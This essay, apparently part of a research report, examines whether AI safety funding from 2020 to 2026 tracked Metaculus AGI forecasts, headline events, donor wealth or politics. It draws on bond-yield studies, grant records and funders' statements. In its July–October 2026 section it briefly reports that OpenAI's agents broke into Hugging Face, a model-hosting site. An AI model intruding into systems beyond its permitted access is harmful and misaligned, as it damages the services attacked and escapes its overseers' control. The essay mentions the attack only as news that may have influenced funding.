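Financial markets offer much better data for this kind of test. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies the yields of US government bonds around AI releases. A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it is repaid, so yields fall when prices rise. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025, including those of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1-preview.

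The economists measured how yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, then repeated this with 30 days on each side. Where windows overlapped, they treated a day's change as the sum of the effects of all releases whose windows included that day. To see whether the results could be chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and ran the same calculation on each set.

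They also used the strong question on Metaculus to judge what kind of news each release brought. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell around the 17, with p-values of 0.007 for the shorter window and 0.04 for the longer one after a correction for testing many bonds. Yields did not change significantly around the 13. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the median moved earlier by more, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for 20-year bonds.

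This is close to the pattern that a study of safety funding would look for, because the change in yields depends on how the forecast moved and not just on whether there was a release. But the pattern doesn't show that forecasts caused the change. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 days before a typical release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. Andrews and Farboodi also expect Metaculus to react more slowly than markets. They use the forecast to roughly classify the news in each release. Traders may not have looked at it, and the news could have moved yields and forecasts separately.

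The fall in yields is also puzzling. In standard theory, expecting either much faster growth or human extinction makes people less keen to save, which should raise yields. An earlier version of the study, with fewer releases, also found that yields fell, although MIT Sloan's article about it reports a fall in bond prices, which would mean that yields rose. One possible explanation for lower yields is that AI might make wealthy people richer, and they save more of their money. Another is that it might make government debt look safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which is right. Cook and Corlouer's model at least predicts the direction of the effect for a safety study, but a funder might depart from that prediction for reasons just as hard to identify.

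Yields also did not rise when the forecast moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the strong question misses some of what a release reveals. Another Metaculus question asked whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, and its probability rose slightly on average even around the 13 releases that pushed the strong question's date later. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up by the economist Daniel Björkegren, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. A single AGI date may also miss what matters to a safety funder about a release.

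The bond study could also check the influence of unrelated events more thoroughly than a grants study could. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse alone could have moved yields. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis leaving out each release, each pair and each group of three in turn. The result kept the same direction, but leaving out some pairs or groups of three made it statistically insignificant. A funding study with three or four useful milestones would have at most one left after dropping three.

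Grants are also too slow for this method. Treasury yields change every trading day, while a large funder might make a few big safety grants in a month, or none, after months of discussion. The windows would have to be much longer to catch a response. Even with bonds, the rank correlation between forecasts and yields was no longer significant in the 30-day window, which includes more unrelated news. There were 16 release dates in 2025, or one every 23 days on average, so a six-month window after one of them would typically include about seven more.

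A study of grants could still sort milestones by what happened to forecasts, but it would have few milestones to sort. There are about 120 million ways to choose 13 releases out of 30, so a clear pattern among them is unlikely to be luck. With six milestones, three of which moved forecasts, there are only 20 ways to choose three. Even the clearest result, in which the three largest funding increases followed exactly the three milestones that moved forecasts, would occur by chance one time in 20.

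## Did funding move with the forecasts or with the headline events?

Safety funding has not followed the public forecasts closely. It grew fastest in 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the dates forecast on Metaculus were mostly moving later. Funding from governments and AI companies followed headline events more closely, with their first large commitments coming in the year after ChatGPT's release, but the established philanthropies' safety grants hardly rose that year.

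The table compares five episodes. The last column gives the likely time between a funder's decision and its appearance in the public record.

| Episode | Forecast dates | Forecast route predicts | Headline route predicts | What safety funding did | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020–October 2021 | Weak: 15 years later | Fall | Little change | Probably rose, through a few large gifts | Months |
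| March–June 2022 | Weak: about 14 years earlier | Rise | Little change | Rose, through a fund that opened before the forecasts plunged | Days to four months |
| November 2022–December 2023 | Both earlier | Rise | Rise | Philanthropies: little change. Governments and companies: first large commitments | Weeks to a year |
| Early 2025–mid-2026 | Both later | Fall | Little change | At least doubled | Months to over a year |
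| July–October 2026 | Both earlier | Rise | Rise | Very large commitments in August | About a month for totals, longer for single grants |

The routes make different predictions for only three of these episodes, and each of the three has its own problem.

### Later dates and large gifts in 2021

The weak question's forecast moved from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, which would have given a funder who followed it less reason to hurry. Nobody has a reliable funding total for either year, so the best available check is whether large gifts stopped. They continued in 2021, when two donors gave MIRI $19.6 million and Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI about $11 million. Those gifts add up to about $31 million, compared with the $10–50 million that Toby Ord estimated for the whole field in 2020.

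The evidence is too weak to credit headline events instead. The MIRI donations came when cryptocurrency prices were high, and the other grant covered five years of work at one research centre. This report gives only the year for each, so either could have come after October.

The Metaculus date may have been a bad guide to what funders believed. In the year after August 2020, Kokotajlo moved his median date about four years earlier. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, gradually moved hers ten years earlier between September 2020 and August 2022. If funders thought more like Cotra than like the Metaculus crowd, the forecast explanation predicts a rise in funding in 2021, and the episode no longer counts against it.

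### Spring 2022: the right timing for the wrong reason

Between about March and 19 June 2022, the weak date moved from October 2042 to January 2029, without any release that the general public could try. If forecasts drive funding, safety grants should have risen soon afterwards, and they did. By June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million.

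But the donors had set the money aside before the forecasts fell sharply. When the Future Fund opened at the end of February, it planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could in principle give $1 billion. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. AI grants rose that spring mainly because a new fund had started making them.

The timing alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the forecasts drove the fund's AI grants. Much of the fund's AI money went through "regrantors", outside people with their own budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund tried this with 20 people in late February and expanded it to more than 100 in early April, the same weeks in which Google announced PaLM and the weak date fell sharply. It usually approved their grants within 72 hours, so AI grants would have climbed just as the forecasts fell. But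 the fund's stated aim was to find projects that its staff had never heard of.

A more useful test is whether the fund gave a larger share of its money to AI after the forecasts fell. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars. The AI figure for staff-led grants is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| How the fund chose grants | Total | AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call, with applications closing on 21 March | 27 | 5 | 19% |
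| Regrantors, mostly from early April | 31 | 11 | 35% |
| Staff | 73 | 4 | 5% |

Open-call applicants wrote their proposals before the plunge, while most regrantors chose grants during or after it. The higher AI share among regrants is what we would expect if funding moved with the forecasts. But different people chose the regrants and the open-call grants, and many regrants were small sums for students and career changers, who are common in AI safety. The fund may also have picked regrantors who already cared about AI. The 5% for staff grants suggests that the fund's leaders were not rushing money into AI that spring.

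Their published forecast points the same way. On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes for analysis that would change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. He described his probability per year as highest at the start and about half as high by 2100. If it falls in a straight line from 2*c* to *c* over those 77 years, then

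77 × 1.5*c* = 0.6

so *c* is about 0.5% a year, and the total reaches 50% in the early 2080s. The median on the Metaculus strong question was 2040 that October.

The definitions differ, since Beckstead's required AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. He also said the numbers were his own and not necessarily his team's or donors'. Even so, a fund whose head held this view in September was probably not acting on much shorter timelines in April.

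The prize is also unusual evidence of how far a forecast would have to move to matter to a funder. The fund said that its thinking would change significantly if it put the probability of AGI by 2043 at 10% or 45%, and that changes in its views could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The Metaculus median of 2040 implied a probability above 50%, past the upper threshold, but the fund evidently hadn't adopted that forecast. It offered $500,000 to anyone whose arguments moved it to that threshold, and more for larger changes. FTX went bankrupt seven weeks later, so it is unknown what the fund would have done next.

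### FTX and ChatGPT, 19 days apart

FTX's bankruptcy and ChatGPT's release both came in November 2022, which makes a simple comparison of 2022 and 2023 almost worthless.

The lost donor was big enough to hide a substantial response. The Future Fund committed about $32 million to AI safety in its first five months. At that pace it would have given

32 / 5 × 12 ≈ 77

or about $77 million a year. The three main philanthropic funders for which there are figures gave about $80 million between them in 2023. If ChatGPT had brought in another $50 million, total philanthropic funding could still have fallen. The pace may not have lasted, of course, since a new fund often begins with a burst of grants.

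The bankruptcy also gave the remaining funders a reason to give more. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, explains that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. The collapse cut its estimate of future funding for this work by more than half. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that the benefit of funding grows with the logarithm of the total, so if a field has *x* dollars, the value of one more is proportional to

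1 / *x*

Halving *x* doubles the value of the next dollar. By this reasoning, Open Philanthropy should have shifted money towards AI safety in 2023 even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

Berger mentions several other changes in the same period, some of which had the opposite effect. The table lists the main ones and their likely effects on Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants.

| Change | Likely effect | Route |
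|---|---|---|
| Its available assets fell by about half during 2022 | Down | Neither |
| The Future Fund's grantees needed a new funder | Up | Neither |
| It set a higher standard for grants after FTX collapsed | Down | Neither |
| It lifted a pause on new catastrophic-risk commitments early in 2023 | Up | Neither |
| Governments became more open to AI policy | Up | Headline |
| Rapid progress made Berger expect AI to matter more | Up | Closest to the forecast route |

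The pause alone could produce a misleading jump in funding. If Open Philanthropy held back grants over the winter and approved them once the pause ended, a monthly chart would show safety grants jumping within a few months of ChatGPT's release, and anyone who didn't know about the pause would probably credit the release.

The loss of assets may have affected AI grants less than it seems. Berger argues that many global health grants are about equally cost-effective, so a slightly higher standard for funding rules out many of them. Grants against catastrophic risks vary more, with some far above the standard and some far below, so raising it changes fewer decisions.

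Open Philanthropy's grants to reduce catastrophic risks had not increased much by March 2024, and Berger says the expansion in 2023 was more in staff than in money. He also says the organisation was surprised by the public's interest in ChatGPT but not by the technology. Some of his colleagues had already assumed a high chance of such breakthroughs.

This favours the forecast route, because ChatGPT's release was very famous but did little to change some grantmakers' expectations, and they gave little extra money afterwards. If funding followed headline events, it should have risen, and Berger noted that new laws, international meetings and government AI safety institutes had made this work more promising. But with smaller assets, a higher standard for grants and too few staff, Open Philanthropy might have given about the same amount whatever its forecasts were. It may also have responded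 to ChatGPT by hiring, with the extra money following in 2025.

One 2023 grant looks odd if publicity drives funding. That year the Center for AI Safety made headlines around the world with a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Open Philanthropy then gave it a final grant of $1,866,559, about a year of operating costs (*Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023*, 2023). The grant description gives no reason for ending support. The publicity may have made the organisation easier for other donors to fund, in which case it raised funding from them instead.

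### Governments and companies in 2023

Governments and companies responded much more visibly. The UK announced £100 million for its taskforce on foundation models 145 days after ChatGPT's release and 41 days after GPT-4's. The Frontier Model Forum announced its $10 million safety fund 329 days after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants 50 days later. Neither the British government nor these companies had made a comparable commitment to outside safety work before.

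Funding could have followed either the forecasts or the headline events, because forecasts were moving earlier too. But forecasts don't easily explain why these funders waited until 2023. Both Metaculus dates had their largest recorded fall in spring 2022, and no government launched a large safety fund that summer. However, a government advised by typical AI researchers would also have waited, since those researchers' forecasts had barely moved by then.

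Government behavior in 2024 gives the headline route some further support. Berger reports less political appetite for AI safety that year than in 2023, and mentions the Californian governor's veto of a bill that would have required risk assessments from AI developers. Political interest faded, as interest in a news story does, even though models kept improving and researchers shortened their forecasts by five years between October 2023 and December 2024.

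Philanthropy may have affected how governments responded when AI suddenly became a political issue. Berger argues that Open Philanthropy's earlier grants had put experts in a position to advise governments, and that policymakers would otherwise have acted more slowly. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible. The grants rested partly on a forecast by his co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years. If Berger is right, both forecasts and headline events contributed to the 2023 commitments, because a forecast helped motivate the grants that supported the experts, and publicity years later led governments to listen to them.

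### Early 2025 to mid-2026: more money as the dates moved later

The clearest mismatch between public forecasts and funding came after the first reasoning models. The weak date reached its earliest point, October 2026, at the end of 2024, and the strong date reached April 2030 by February 2025. By July 2026, the weak date had moved back to August 2028 and the strong date to October 2032.

Funding rose in 2025 and again in the first half of 2026. Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Longview Philanthropy also more than doubled the money it directed that year, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Longview then added about $177 million to its running total in the first half of 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation had about $130 million in grants made or nearly final by the middle of the year. Their combined total for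 those six months was about $307 million, compared with about $60 million in all of 2025. All of it came before the Metaculus dates moved clearly earlier.

Some of the 2025 money could have been a delayed response to the reasoning models. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 areas and planned to give about $40 million over five months. That is nearly two thirds of the $63.6 million in AI safety grants listed in its public records for all of 2024. Applications stayed open until 15 April, less than four months after OpenAI announced o3 and within a few months of when the forecasts gave their earliest dates. A grantmaker alarmed by o1-preview in September 2024 could have planned such a call over the winter.

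The 2026 funding is harder to explain by forecasts, because the forecast dates had been moving later for more than a year. Coefficient Giving's plans for AI were still cautious in March 2026, but it committed $352 million in August. Metaculus offered no obvious reason for the change, since its date for weakly general AI moved about ten months later between October 2025 and July 2026.

Slow adjustment is a better defence of the forecast route. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their money a year in 2022, while their model recommended about 30% for a funder who expected AGI around 2030. Suppose a funder accepts the higher figure but can only double her spending each year, because she has to hire staff and find good projects. Getting from 3% to 30% takes

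log₂(30 / 3) ≈ 3.3

years. If she changed her mind in early 2023, she would still be increasing her grants in 2026, even if her forecast had since moved a year or two later. Coefficient Giving's hiring fits this story. Its team grew from about 110 people in March 2024 to nearly 150 by the end of that year, and it still names staff time as its main limit.

But slow adjustment would fit almost any rise in funding. With a delay of up to three years, the money committed in 2025 could be a response to the 2022 papers, ChatGPT, GPT-4, o1-preview or the gap that FTX left. Headline events can also affect funding slowly. A wealthy person who first heard of AI safety in 2023 might spend two years choosing an adviser before giving much.

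More ordinary changes in grantmaking also contributed. In spring 2026, two Coefficient Giving managers led a project to speed up grant decisions. The organisation also encouraged grantees to ask for more, including larger computing budgets and higher salaries. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. Some of the money in the August total might therefore have gone out later under the old procedures.

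### July to October 2026: everything at once

Both Metaculus dates moved clearly earlier between 26 July and 26 October 2026. AI safety was constantly in the news during those months. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and in September the heads of several large technology companies went to the White House to sign an agreement on policing AI.

The money was large by the standards of earlier years:

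| Date | Commitment | How much is for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Hewlett Foundation: $100 million over five years | Part, not specified |
| August | Coefficient Giving: $352 million | Nearly all |
| By 9 September | Project Tailwind opens | All, but no total announced |
| 18 October | Anthropic: 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund | Unknown |

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. Anthropic's planned public benefit fund is much bigger but may have little to do with safety. The fund would receive a 5% stake in the company, which The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* values at around $100 billion if Anthropic reaches the $2 trillion valuation investors hope for. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), the plan still needs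 shareholders' approval, and one of its announced aims is to spend $200 million studying the labour market. Adding $100 billion to the record of safety funding would be misleading, since it would dwarf every other commitment there.

The data from these months can't show whether funding moved with the forecasts or with the headline events, because funding would be expected to rise either way and the readings are too sparse to put the changes in order. Coefficient Giving's August grants might have come before or after most of the movement on Metaculus. Many of the grants must also have been in preparation before the Hugging Face attack. Coefficient Giving once approved a grant in 12 days, but it is unlikely to have started and finished $352 million of grants in one month.

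The attack could also have influenced funding by either route. It made alarming news, and it showed how well AI agents could plan and work together, which might have shortened some people's timelines. A donor who gave in September after reading about it might not know whether the attack itself or a shorter timeline had persuaded her.

Funding also influenced the headlines. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to help investigate the attack, and Stan points out that Redwood was relying on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant helped pay for the people whose findings made the news. Coefficient Giving has since committed more than $70 million to Redwood over two years, but a chart showing only the publicity and this larger grant would miss the earlier grant's role.

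### Did funders act on forecasts that outsiders couldn't see?

Funders may have ignored Metaculus and still acted on their own timelines. In a September 2026 post, the head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving explained why the organisation was giving more and faster. Her first reason was that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. Her own timelines had shortened too, because of progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, the revenue of AI companies and her daily use of AI. In 2025 the organisation also set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years.

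This is the best evidence for the forecast route in the record, because it comes from someone who decides on the grants. It would also explain why funding rose while the Metaculus dates were moving later, because none of her four reasons depends on the specific tasks in the Metaculus questions, such as assembling a model car or playing a 1980s video game.

The post does not date her change of mind, however. Most of the individual forecasters who published repeated forecasts moved to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in the first months of 2026. Her shorter timelines could help explain both the doubling in 2025 and the large grants of 2026 if she adopted them in early 2025, but only the 2026 grants if she shifted when those forecasters did.

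Her second reason is the prospect of new donors, which has nothing to do with AI timelines. Coefficient Giving is also expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, and shorter AI timelines are not an obvious reason to do so. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026, about the same rate of growth as its AI grants. Worries about AI could account for some of the biosecurity growth, since AI might help people make biological weapons. But a general expansion clearly accounts for part of the growth in AI funding.

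She adds that most of the organisation's AI work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer. If so, a change in her forecast should affect how quickly the organisation spends the money more than whether it spends it.

Three examples from 2022 suggest no pattern in whether funders' private forecasts moved before the public ones, and three are too few to establish one. Open Philanthropy staff who had already expected breakthroughs were ahead of the crowd forecast. Beckstead expected AGI much later than the crowd did. Cotra's forecast of 2040 was close to the strong question's date that year.

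It is also unclear whose forecast counts. Open Philanthropy reported that the judges of its 2023 essay contest gave probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranging from about 10% to about 45%. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, these imply median arrival dates of around 2155 and 2046. The range within this one organisation happens to match the two thresholds that the Future Fund thought would change its grantmaking. If the more worried judges gained influence over the budget, safety funding could rise a lot without anyone changing their forecast.

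Open Philanthropy did read public forecasts. Its *Blog Posts* includes a July 2023 article about a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute a $75,000 prize for its 2022 tournament, and called the results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. One of the contest's two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years. So Open Philanthropy was rewarding people who forecast later dates shortly before it began its largest expansion of AI grants. It seems to have treated outside forecasts as arguments to consider, and it didn't adjust its budget to match them.

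People can use a private forecast to explain any pattern of grants if nobody has to say what the forecast was or when it changed. The Future Fund avoided this problem with its prize by publishing in advance its forecast and the changes to it that would matter. No other large safety funder seems to have done the same.

### Or did they act on wealth and politics?

Donors' wealth explains several episodes without any forecasts. Cryptocurrency prices were high before the gifts of 2021 and the opening of the Future Fund in 2022. Open Philanthropy's assets fell, with much of the fall due to Meta's share price, before a year of little growth. The new money of 2026 comes partly from people who own, or hope soon to own, valuable shares in AI companies. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings to create the largest charitable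 organisations in the world.

Anthropic's plan would link giving to the value of AI companies very tightly. Its board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline were $2 trillion, a rise to $3 trillion could take the fund from 5% of $2 trillion to 7% of $3 trillion:

0.05 × 2,000 = 100

0.07 × 3,000 = 210

The company's value would rise by half, and the fund would more than double, from $100 billion to $210 billion. Stan points out that independent checks on AI companies also increasingly depend on the companies' value.

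But wealth only determines how much donors can give, and they still have to choose where to give it. In 2025 Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by a little over 50%. If its wider AI figure had grown at the same rate, it would have risen from $168 million to about $252 million, but it reached $351 million. So roughly $100 million of the increase came from AI getting a larger share, which a bigger budget can't explain. A change in forecasts could explain it, but so could better proposals, more AI grantmakers, or new donors who had asked for their money to go to AI.

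Forecasts may also have influenced which causes the new fortunes will fund. The New Indian Express reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that many of the company's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which has long treated AI safety as a priority. They joined or started an AI company partly because they expected AI to become very powerful. Any such influence began long before the money existed, so no recent change in a forecast series would show it.

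Political openings explain the UK taskforce well, and perhaps some philanthropy. A funder who thinks governments are suddenly willing to listen has a reason to pay for policy work that year, whatever her timeline. But this explanation fits 2024 and 2025 poorly. By Berger's account, political interest in AI safety had declined, yet Coefficient Giving then doubled its spending. Public concern was high again by October 2026, when a poll reported by The National found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. By then, funders had already made most of that year's large safety grants.

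### Different funders, different answers

The answer depends a good deal on the type of funder:

| Type of funder | In the year after ChatGPT | Early 2025 to mid-2026, as Metaculus dates moved later | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established philanthropies | Little change | Coefficient Giving at least doubled; SFF gave about what it had in 2023 | Private forecasts, plus budgets and staff |
| Newer private donors | FTX lost | Longview and others grew quickly | Wealth |
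| Governments | First large commitment, in the UK | Smaller research funds | Headlines and politics |
| AI companies and linked foundations | Two funds of $10 million | OpenAI Foundation began making large grants | Wealth and public pressure |

The established philanthropies had been funding safety work for years, so they learned less from ChatGPT than anyone else did. They are the funders most plausibly influenced by forecasts, but their grants also depend most on hiring and on the plans of one or two donors. SFF planned no large increase for 2026, while Coefficient Giving was nearly tripling its grants. SFF's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, has worried about AI for a long time, so his forecast may already have been short. He is also supporting Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give about $20 million in 2026, so SFF's budget understates his giving.

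There is almost no evidence on whether forecasts influenced newer donors. Longview's total rises when it gains clients as well as when existing ones give more. Some clients may have come to Longview because they thought AGI was close, but they haven't published their reasons.

Government funding best fits the explanation that money followed headline events, mainly because of when that funding began. A minister can't easily spend £100 million on a danger that voters have never heard of, however short her advisers' timelines are. The UK's AI Security Institute is a partial exception, since it set up a new research fund in 2025, after political interest had cooled. An established institute can keep making grants without another high-profile AI release.

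AI companies are the hardest funders to judge from outside. They see their own models months before the public does, so their private forecasts could be better informed than anyone else's. They also have more to gain than other funders from appearing responsible when the public is worried. Anthropic announced its benefit fund during a backlash against AI and shortly before a planned stock market listing, and either could have affected the timing.

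These differences can reverse the result of a study that looks only at totals. The main philanthropic and government research grants of 2023 came to about $90 million. Adding the whole UK taskforce, worth about $125 million, raises the total to about $215 million. A researcher who includes the taskforce would find that safety funding jumped within five months of ChatGPT's release, while one who counts only established philanthropies would find almost no response.
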